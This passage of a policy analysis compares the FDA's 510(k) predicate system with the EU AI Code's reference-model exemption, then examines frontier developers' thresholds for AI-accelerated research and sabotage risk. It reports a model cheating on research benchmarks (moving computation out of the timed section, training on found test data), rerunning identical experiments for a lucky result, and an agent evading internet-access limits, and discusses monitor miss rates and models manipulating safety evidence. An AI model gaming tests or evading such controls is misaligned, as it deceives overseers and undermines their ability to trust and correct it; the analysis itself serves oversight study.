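The case does not show how often the FDA clears unsafe devices through 510(k), because the implant was already notorious when the researchers traced it. It was also not a typical use of the route, because metal-on-metal hips were class III devices that Congress had let through 510(k) temporarily, until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. Congress told the FDA in 1990 to schedule an end to this arrangement, but in December 2012 manufacturers could still use 510(k) for 19 types of class III device.

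### The 2011 verdict and its aftermath

A year and a half before the article appeared, an Institute of Medicine committee had rejected 510(k) even for class II devices, the moderate-risk products the route was designed for. All 13 members agreed that 510(k) does not ensure safety and effectiveness, according to Cardiovascular Business' *IOM chair discusses 510(k) report*. The FDA described assuring safety as one of the programme's aims, but the Institute of Medicine replied that Congress had not given the programme that purpose and that equivalence reviews generally require no evidence of safety or effectiveness.

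Policy & Medicine's *Institute of Medicine Report Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) quotes the committee's conclusion that the 510(k) process cannot become a real safety evaluation while the standard is equivalence to "any previously cleared device". More careful reviews would not fix this, because a reviewer can compare two devices perfectly and still not know whether the older one is safe. The committee wanted the FDA to stop investing in the process and design a replacement. The new system would combine review before sale with better monitoring afterwards, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011).

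Device makers objected sharply, and the National Law Review did not expect the recommendation to succeed. The number of devices that use this route helps explain why. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that about 98% of devices that need review before sale use it, and defends it as the right approach for most medical devices. Sending them all through premarket approval would mean roughly fifty times as many full reviews. If an infusion pump differs from a long-established model only in its casing, a new trial would be expensive and doctors would learn very little from it.

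The defence is strongest when the predicate has a good record in use and the new device differs from it in ways engineers understand. The law also lets a chain start from a device the FDA has assessed. If a manufacturer finds no suitable predicate for a low- or moderate-risk device, it can ask the FDA to classify the device by its risks and the controls needed to manage them. Once classified, that device can serve as a predicate for others.

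The 2011 report did not end 510(k), and the rule about unsafe predicates has changed little. In February 2012, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said the law required his staff to accept an eligible predicate, even one its manufacturer had voluntarily recalled, unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market. RAPS reported that a law passed later that year would give the FDA some means of closing this gap, though less directly than campaigners wanted. The U.S. Code still bars only predicates that the FDA has removed or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated.

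The FDA has since tried to influence which predicates manufacturers choose. In September 2023 it issued three draft guidances, which it presented in a webinar, *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023). One of them, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, advises against predicates with a design-related recall. According to Lockwood's *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, it also favours predicates that the FDA cleared using well-established methods, that perform at least as safely as expected and that don't have certain kinds of known safety problems.

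This advice could have led a manufacturer to avoid citing a recalled hip implant as a predicate. But it covers only the predicate that a manufacturer cites, so a device whose predicate had not been recalled could still descend from one that had. Even in final form, the advice would not bind manufacturers. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed it as "under construction", along with guidance on clinical data and on evidence for implants.

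Manufacturers can also ask the FDA for written feedback on their choice of predicate before they apply. A draft agreement between the FDA and the industry would add a second round of early feedback by the end of 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA Releases Draft Commitments Letter For Medical Devices Review, Public Meeting Scheduled* (2026). Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip, wants a stricter remedy. She told Kim, writing for the University of California, that high-risk devices should go through randomised trials, which even premarket approval does not always involve.

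### Reference models in the EU Code

The European Union's rules for AI include a similar comparison. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The chapter is part of a Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) described the Code that month as an incentive for safer practices.

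The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. A model can serve as the reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment and mitigation process. In the second case, the developer must have judged its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it.
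- The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the model's relevant architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and the tools and access available to it.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the Code, a developer is assumed to have sufficient visibility into all of its own models. The same assumption applies to someone else's model only if the developer has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Otherwise, the developer would have to show that it knows enough about the model. Since companies rarely give rivals the parameters of their closed models, most developers will find it easiest to use their own models as references.

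The developer must then foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur with the new model. The model must score no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, though the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its information.

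If the model passes, the developer does not have to arrange an independent evaluation of that risk before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to make routine updates to the report every six months. The developer still has to send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

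*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. This is a sensible use of the rule, because repeating every test on a weaker model with the same safeguards would take time that evaluators could spend on the strongest one.

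### Whether a developer could build a chain

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then releases model B without an outside evaluation on the grounds that it is similarly safe. A year later, the developer wants to release model C, which is slightly more capable than B. If it can compare C with B, small increases could add up over successive releases, as in the drift calculation. If it must compare C with A, it has to measure the whole increase since A, and later models will eventually fail the comparison.

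The Code's wording favours the stricter reading. A model released after the chapter's publication can be a reference only if it has completed the full process. That process includes independent evaluation, which B skipped. The rule for a model whose reference loses its status also supports this reading. It requires the developer to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, so a model with such parts outstanding has not completed it.

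A developer could nevertheless argue that B must have completed the full process, using the exemptions the Code allows, because every model has to do so before release. The Code does not explicitly rule out this argument. However, it requires signatories to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which counts against a reading that lets untested differences accumulate. Adding a sentence to the Code stating that a model with exemptions for a risk cannot be a reference for that risk would rule the argument out. Developers would then have to do a full assessment whenever a model differed too much from the last fully assessed one.

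Even under the strict reading, developers could compare new models with older ones that never went through the process. Any model on the market before the chapter was published meets the first condition without a full assessment under the Code, much as devices from before 1976 could serve as predicates without a trial. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is one such model, though it would still have to meet the third condition. Anthropic was uncertain whether it had crossed a capability threshold, but that uncertainty is not necessarily reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable.

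The damage is limited because new models must score close to the old one. A developer could not use a model from early 2025 to excuse a far more capable 2026 model from assessment, but could use it to excuse a smaller model of about the same ability. Under the strict reading, the exemption for older models lets developers compare many new models with an unassessed one, but not use those new models as the basis for further comparisons.

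Even a fully assessed reference model depends partly on the developer's own judgement. The developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. It must send its report to the AI Office, but the Office doesn't have to approve it. Independent evaluators normally test the model too, but a developer that searches for qualified evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them if it takes the extra uncertainty into account. A developer that wrongly judged its first model acceptable could use that judgement to justify testing the next one less.

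A separate exemption has weaker conditions. A developer does not have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The Code does not require an assessment of the downloadable model. Security measures protect a model from theft, and theft matters less if thieves can download a better model. But as with Google's clause on security levels, the downloadable model could be the developer's own.

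### How the two rules differ

| | 510(k) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reference | The manufacturer | The developer |
| Who decides whether the products are similar | The FDA | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office |
| Whether the reference needs a full assessment | No | Yes, unless it was on the market before the chapter's publication |
| What happens if the reference proves unsafe | The FDA can no longer accept it for new comparisons if the agency has removed it or a court has ruled against it | The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped |

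Under 510(k), a manufacturer cannot declare its own device equivalent, so the FDA provides an outside check that the EU Code lacks. But the Code is stricter about what the company making the comparison must know. American law's requirement is narrower. For certain older high-risk predicates, the manufacturer must certify that it has searched for known safety problems and summarised what it found.

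The EU Code also deals better with a reference that turns out to be unsafe. The American provision on removed predicates stops new comparisons but does not reopen earlier clearances, so the FDA would have to act separately against devices it had already cleared. Under the Code, a reference that loses its status affects every model that depends on it. A widely used AI model can still remain on the market for six months with unfinished tests, which is a long time, but the developer's other duties continue during that period. A serious incident involving the reference can require the developer to update its reports on models compared with it sooner, and if the developer finds that a model's risks are unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

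All of this depends on someone discovering the problem. Joint replacement registries in Australia and Britain, which neither DePuy nor the FDA ran, exposed the problem with the hip implant. Outside evaluators could do the same for AI models, but the Code guarantees them access to the reference model only if it went through the full process. The exemption removes that guarantee for models compared with it. If a developer has overlooked a dangerous difference between the two models, outsiders will be less likely to find it.

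## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

AI developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. If a model makes that work faster, its successor arrives sooner and may speed up the work further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the company's threshold intended to detect this feedback loop in its early stages.

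Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that faster AI research could by itself very quickly bring on the other dangers the company tracks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI has a similar threshold because new risks could appear faster than it can find and reduce them with its current oversight. OpenAI also fears that people could lose control of the AI system.

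The speed at which models improve depends partly on the developer's decisions, so measuring it alone isn't a reliable way to detect the loop. A company can change that speed by hiring more researchers, buying more chips, releasing a model sooner or stopping training for a month, none of which changes what its current models can do. Anthropic therefore wants to measure AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up that comes from AI doing the research.

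### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". This definition is concrete, but it depends on what entry-level researchers do, which Anthropic decides. If managers give routine coding to the model and ask junior staff to plan experiments instead, the model must be able to plan experiments to reach the threshold. The threshold can rise with each task the company hands over, even if nobody intends it to.

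The higher threshold was a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute. Anthropic would count it as crossed if the effective compute behind the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The company estimated that each year computing power had grown 4.2-fold, more efficient algorithms had added a 2.8-fold gain, and improvements made after the main training had added a 3-fold gain. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

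The baseline period was fixed, but the calculation covered every developer and counted growth from any cause. A rival could in principle have triggered Anthropic's threshold by buying enough chips, without any help from AI, although its computing power would have had to grow more than a hundredfold in a year.

In version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic replaced both thresholds with the question of whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. The definition no longer referred to the job at Anthropic, and because it concerned what the model could do, extra chips and rivals' releases no longer counted. It was still ambiguous because, as Anthropic later acknowledged, readers could take a doubling to mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive.

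Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, settled on capabilities. It considers the threshold met in either of two situations:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

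A doubling due to hiring or new chips does not count, because AI must be the cause. According to a footnote, doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 in a year.

Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, and published its assessment of the model on 7 April, five days after version 3.1 took effect. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. By that estimate, the model would have crossed the threshold if the threshold had meant doubling productivity. Anthropic says it had always meant the pace of progress, and its reasoning is sound, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait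 for the same chips to run their experiments. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the wording so that the model would pass, but its staff were already using the model when it ruled out the productivity reading.

The April version also dropped the fixed period. Its baseline was the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, a counterfactual that nobody can observe once researchers use AI every day.

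Version 3.4, from July, restored part of the historical comparison. Suppose capabilities have been improving by 15 points a year on some index. Then the easy ideas run out, and the rate would fall to 7 without AI but stays at 15 with it. Progress is now more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, so under the April wording Anthropic might have to count the threshold as crossed, although nothing has visibly accelerated. Under the July wording, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions, which in this example means at least 30 points a year.

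Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, the trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. The new comparison is also harder to manipulate, because the fastest past rate is on record and stays fixed unless the company reclassifies which generations it built without significant help from AI. The drawback is that AI could take over much of the research without triggering this condition if overall progress stays steady.

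### OpenAI's comparison with 2024

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Researchers who joined after 2024 have no such baseline at OpenAI, and fewer staff will have one as people leave.

The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI's leading indicator for it is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is the sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024 mentioned earlier. In OpenAI's example, a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 would take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

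Requiring the pace to last for several months guards against a single lucky result, but it conflicts with OpenAI's promise to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would complete six generations in about six months. If it became alarmed and stopped after the second, the pace might never last long enough to meet the lagging indicator. OpenAI would then have to rely on the leading indicator or on its own judgement that the pace could have continued.

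### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

To look for a speed-up, Anthropic combines the results of many tests into one number per model. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and calls its own version the AECI. Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. In its standard form, a model of ability C should score

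1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Anthropic estimates all these values together from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, so a model can have a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. The scores are least certain at the top. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, and a model with nearly full marks could be slightly or far above a test's level.

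Anthropic then plots its own models' scores over time, keeping only those that set a new record. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so the choice of breakpoint alone determined whether the rate of progress appeared to have doubled.

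In Anthropic's chart, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend line breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it breaks at Claude Opus 4.6. In the second case, the line after the break covers only the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It describes the ratio as relatively stable when groups are left out, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. It considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and it makes that choice itself because most of the benchmarks are internal.

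### Release dates

The ratio also depends on when the company releases its models. Suppose the trend is 15 points a year and the next model is 10 points better than the last. If the company releases it after 4 months, capabilities have improved at a rate of 30 points a year, and the ratio is 2. If it releases the same model after 8 months, the rate is 15 points a year, and the ratio is 1. For a single step,

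ratio = gain / (trend × years since the last model),

so doubling the wait halves the ratio. Waiting is expensive when competitors are also releasing models, which makes it an unlikely way to stay under the threshold. But companies delay releases for many other reasons, and each delay has the same effect on the measure.

Mythos Preview has at least two possible dates. Staff began using an early version 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, and Anthropic published the card 61 days after that release. A line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would be more than three times as steep with the earlier date as with the later one. Anthropic mentions release dates when describing one of its checks, but it never made Mythos Preview generally available and does not state which date it used for the model.

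Using release dates for some models and internal-use dates for others would be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was also used internally before its release. For this threshold, the date of internal use is arguably more relevant for every model, because a model can speed up research as soon as researchers start using it, even if it is never released to the public.

### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

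Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up but that AI had not doubled it, and gave four reasons. Its most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the research details are sensitive. The interviewees were judging their own achievements in hindsight, so they may have underestimated how much AI helped.

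The company also points out that the measurement "looks backward" while the threshold "looks forward". The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI speedup in that work came from earlier models. The threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will do for later models, which nobody had yet observed. This is correct but not very reassuring, because if Opus 4.6 had already doubled the pace of research, a more capable successor would presumably do at least as much, and Anthropic would have learned of the loop one model late.

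Anthropic also argues that productivity gains like the fourfold one do not carry over fully to research progress, because promising ideas need large experiments and therefore chips. It estimates that progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and that doubling the pace would need a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

Anthropic does not publish the elasticity behind this estimate, meaning how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and doubling its speed takes a 40-fold productivity gain, as Anthropic's figures suggest, the elasticity is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.4, the same gain would make progress 1.7 times as fast, and a gain of less than sixfold would double its speed. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on this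 elasticity. The fourfold figure is also weak, because it comes from a survey that Anthropic, in its later card for Claude Opus 4.7, describes as an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses.

Anthropic followed up early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but either smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it concentrated on claims that the model had done something impressive. It would have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

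The decision rested mainly on everyday experience, not on these four reasons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judged from conversations with staff and from watching their work that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial that still contained errors after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. In another, it ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, in search of a lucky measurement.

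In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but did not hold one. It stated its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

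Outsiders can check only part of this. They can apply the method to public benchmark scores, but their result will differ from Anthropic's because Anthropic also uses internal benchmarks. They can read the examples of failures, which Anthropic selected. They cannot check the interviews or the elasticity, although Anthropic gave some external reviewers more detail about the human research. METR and Epoch AI tested the model before its release, and Anthropic took their findings into account.

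### What later system cards found

Anthropic's next card, for Claude Opus 4.7, suggested that Mythos Preview might be an exception. Anthropic fitted a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 points above that line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. However, Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, so its score is weak evidence of what researchers could achieve with Mythos Preview's help. Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it was not used to calculate the ratio.

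The same applies to other models released that summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 both conclude that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. A measure that uses only record-setting models has few data points, and a company can release several models in a row without adding one.

Claude Mythos 5 set a record in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, rates Mythos 5 well below the company's human engineers at AI research. It describes the model's capabilities as "on the expected trendline", and METR's testing was consistent with this conclusion.

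The expected trend is probably not the one from before Mythos Preview. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend line rose by about 2.3 points between 7 April and 9 June. Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above that line, so a model that matched it in June would still have been about 3.5 points above the line. Unless Anthropic recalibrated the index, Mythos 5 could have been on trend only if the trend had become steeper or the margin of error was wide. Updating a forecast with new data is normal, but in a test for acceleration it moves the baseline, because a jump that looked unusual in April becomes part of the trend used to judge models in June. Anthropic kept a section on the AECI trajectory in its July card for Claude Opus 5.

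### What a training pause does to the measure

Developers paused some of their training for safety reasons in August and September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI widened its restrictions in late September after an agent evaded limits on its internet access.

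The effect of these pauses on measured progress is inferred. A short pause makes little difference. In the release-date example, a two-week delay would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.8. A longer pause could produce a false slowdown followed by a false acceleration. Suppose a company plans to release two models, each 10 points better than the last, in months 4 and 8. A two-month training pause delays the first model to month 6, but research on the second continues and it arrives on time.

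| | No pause | Two-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Month 4, ratio 2 | Month 6, ratio 1.3 |
| Second model | Month 8, ratio 2 | Month 8, ratio 4 |
| Both models together | 20 points in 8 months, ratio 2 | 20 points in 8 months, ratio 2 |

AI contributes the same amount to the research in both columns. An assessor who looks at one model at a time would see no doubling in month 6 and a fourfold speed-up in month 8. Measuring over several models removes the distortion but delays the warning, which is a serious drawback for a threshold meant to trigger early.

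A pause also weakens the argument that Anthropic used to rule out acceleration. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic first checks whether overall progress has sped up, because if it has not, AI is probably not accelerating it. That inference fails when something else is slowing progress down. Anthropic's July revision partly avoids the problem by no longer counting AI-driven gains that only offset a slowdown. But that change is justified only if the slowdown continues, and a pause eventually ends. The policy lets assessors use the rate they expect as well as the rate they observe, so they could still conclude that progress will double once training resumes, though they would have to make that forecast while the measured rate was low.

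Leaving the paused weeks out of the calculation would not fully solve this. Researchers can plan experiments, write code and analyse old results while training is stopped, so counting only training time would make progress look too fast, while counting every calendar day makes it look too slow. A company could publish both figures with the dates of its pauses, which would at least show how much the result depends on how the pauses are counted. It would also have to decide how to treat the paused weeks in later baselines. If including them lowered the trend from 15 points a year to 12, an ordinary rate of 15 would afterwards look like a 25% acceleration.

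### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude leads rather than how fast capabilities improve. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The index avoids the problem of release dates and would show AI taking over research even if the pace of progress stayed steady.

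The share of work that Claude leads depends on what Anthropic assigns to it, so the share reflects the company's willingness to delegate as well as the model's ability. It also depends on the total amount of work. If Claude leads 26 of 100 projects and the company adds 100 small ones that nobody would have bothered with before, all led by Claude, Claude's share rises to 63% even though people still lead the same 74 projects.

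Anthropic also notes that it used its own models for the ratings. A model might credit Claude with decisions that a person made, or overlook Claude's part in work that a person signed. If a newer model does the rating each time, some of the rise could come from the change of rater. Anthropic could test for this by having the same model rate both February's and August's work, and by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. The increase from under 1% to 26% is too large for a small shift in how the raters judge to explain, but the exact share is much less certain.

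The share alone does not determine how much the work speeds up. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise that work, or larger, because Claude also helps with projects it does not lead.

### Separating the model from the company

Anthropic could freeze the baseline for its index, as its earlier policies did with 2018–2024, and compare every later model with the line through Opus 4.6. But computing budgets and staff numbers have changed since then, so an old baseline shows that progress is faster but not why. Freezing the baseline also wouldn't solve the problem with release dates.

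Attribution studies examine what caused a change in the trend. Anthropic's interviews were a simple example. Anthropic could strengthen later studies by recording who proposed, tested and analysed each advance as the work happened, before anyone knew whether the trend would change. It already plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for security threats and other problems. The same logs could show who contributed what, although using Claude to measure Claude's contribution would have the same weakness as the automation index.

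Even complete records would leave some cases undecided. If a company doubles its chips and uses the new ones to run AI researchers, both the chips and the AI are necessary for the gain. An assessor could therefore find a large AI-attributable acceleration or none, depending on whether they credit the AI or the chips. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, which favours caution here.

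Outside reviewers could examine the evidence that companies will not publish. Under version 3.4, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted risk report and publish their comments, including any disagreement. But Anthropic must arrange a review only for models it has already judged to be over the threshold, so a model it mistakenly judged to be below the threshold could go unreviewed. Requiring a review whenever the slope ratio exceeds a set figure, such as 1.5, would have covered Mythos Preview at every breakpoint. The drawbacks would be that some models whose progress came from ordinary research would be reviewed, and more people would have access to trade secrets.

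Direct tests of an AI's abilities do not depend on staffing, chips or calendar time. Anthropic's condition about replacing its researchers and OpenAI's leading indicator are both steps toward such tests. Anthropic thinks AI is unlikely to double the pace of progress unless it can replace many senior researchers or has extreme skill in some core area of the work. If that is right, tests of those abilities could give a warning before the pace changes.

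Good tests are scarce, however. Anthropic's automated research tasks can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, because recent models do too well on them. Mythos Preview also found new ways to cheat. In one task, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in another, it found the test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded invalid attempts from the scores and had people check the best attempts.

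A harder test from outside the company used an unpublished machine learning problem. An early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the problem's five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The estimated time for an experienced engineer to find, build and test those four was several days to a week. The model might have done better with more time to run experiments. But the problem was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback, unlike much AI research.

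Independent researchers may also find it harder to run such tests on publicly available models. Anthropic added a safeguard to Fable 5 that detects requests to help build frontier language models, because it does not want to speed up rivals that may have weaker protections. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker Opus model answers those requests instead, so a researcher who used the apps to test Fable 5's ability to help build such models would be measuring the Opus model.

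## Risk estimates that depend on how the developer uses and guards its model

The usage threshold in Anthropic's safety policy covers AI systems that do enough work, with enough access, to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. It applies only if the systems also have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside major AI companies, where a widely used model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

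Only the capacity for independent action and concealment is a property of the model. The policy gives no figures for reliance or access, so Anthropic decides how much of each meets the threshold, as well as how much to rely on the model and how much access to give it.

For models over the threshold, Anthropic promises to publish an account of their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not commit such sabotage. The argument can be simple while models lack the skills for it, but later it will probably have to include restrictions on what the models can do inside the company.

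Those restrictions can bring a model back under the threshold. Read literally, the policy would then no longer require the argument that made the restrictions necessary. A company can avoid this by treating the restrictions as a condition of staying below the threshold.

How Anthropic uses a model also affects whether it has to report on it. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its released models and on any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those it has already covered. An internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy always qualifies. If the same model did that research under supervision, Anthropic would have to judge whether its risks were high enough to require inclusion.

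### How trust in a model raises its risk

A model that does well in tests and daily work tends to get more tasks, access to more systems and less supervision. The assessment that justified these changes then describes a situation that no longer exists.

Suppose a company's model performs 10,000 sensitive tasks a year and does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000. The company's monitors miss 10% of harmful acts. The expected number of undetected harmful acts is

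tasks × chance of harm per task × share missed = 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year.

Suppose a new model does harm in only 1 of every 40,000 tasks. The company assesses it under the existing arrangements and estimates that monitors will miss 0.025 harmful acts a year. Reassured by this estimate, managers give the model 100,000 tasks a year and check its work less closely, so that monitors now miss 20% of harmful acts. The expected number of missed harmful acts rises to 0.5 a year, twenty times the estimate that justified the expansion. It is also five times the old model's figure, even though the new model is four times as reliable.

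The estimate of 0.025 was correct for the use it assumed. If the company accepts a risk of 0.1, it could instead have calculated that it could expand to 40,000 tasks a year under the old supervision or 20,000 under the lighter supervision. A forecast of 0.1 for either plan would be self-consistent, meaning it would still be true after the company had carried out the plan.

A successful response can look like an overreaction, as with the forecast of 15 incidents, so staff who removed a model's access after a warning may later restore it.

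Greater reliance on a model can affect the risk assessment as well as the risk. Anthropic warns that once AI has automated much of its research, AI systems might also do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and analysts would then have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* already includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend). Such a review does little harm as an additional opinion, but a company that came to depend on it would be assuming that the model is honest in order to show that it is.

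### What Anthropic's risk reports assume

Anthropic's published risk ratings have risen as its models have become more capable. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models deployed in summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet rated its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the blog post *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had raised its misalignment rating from very low to low by August.

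As in the example, the two statements about Mythos Preview are compatible because a model can be less likely to misbehave on any one task and still pose more risk overall if it can do more and people use it for more. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model lists deployment and usage patterns among its evidence, along with checks on training and on abilities such as keeping secrets. When Anthropic published this assessment, staff had been using an early version widely for six weeks. A one-word rating does not show how much of an increase in risk comes from what the model can do and how much from what the company lets it do.

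The August report separates the two better. Some of its claims are about the models themselves, for example that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims are about what would happen if a model were misaligned. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the internal-use threats it considers. These safeguards include monitoring, isolated computing environments and reviews of proposed code changes. If staff stopped reviewing code changes, that would weaken the claims about prevention but not the claims about the models.

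Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards against undetected misalignment that affects everything a model does. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its conclusion about that danger depends more on the model and less on how the company guards it.

Two disclosures from August show how practice can differ from what an assessment assumes. Constantin reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges on platforms used by its contractors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in February, during this period, and the company has since downgraded the verdict it gave there. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case in which agents, AI systems that act on their own, ran without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources. Tests of the models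 could not have uncovered either problem, because both lay in how Anthropic ran the models.

Anthropic disclosed these problems itself, and its policy requires it to discuss noteworthy deviations. But it disclosed the gap in its filters about 15 months after the gap began. Until the gap ended in April, anyone who relied on the February verdict was relying on safeguards that were partly switched off.

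### One model with two levels of safeguards

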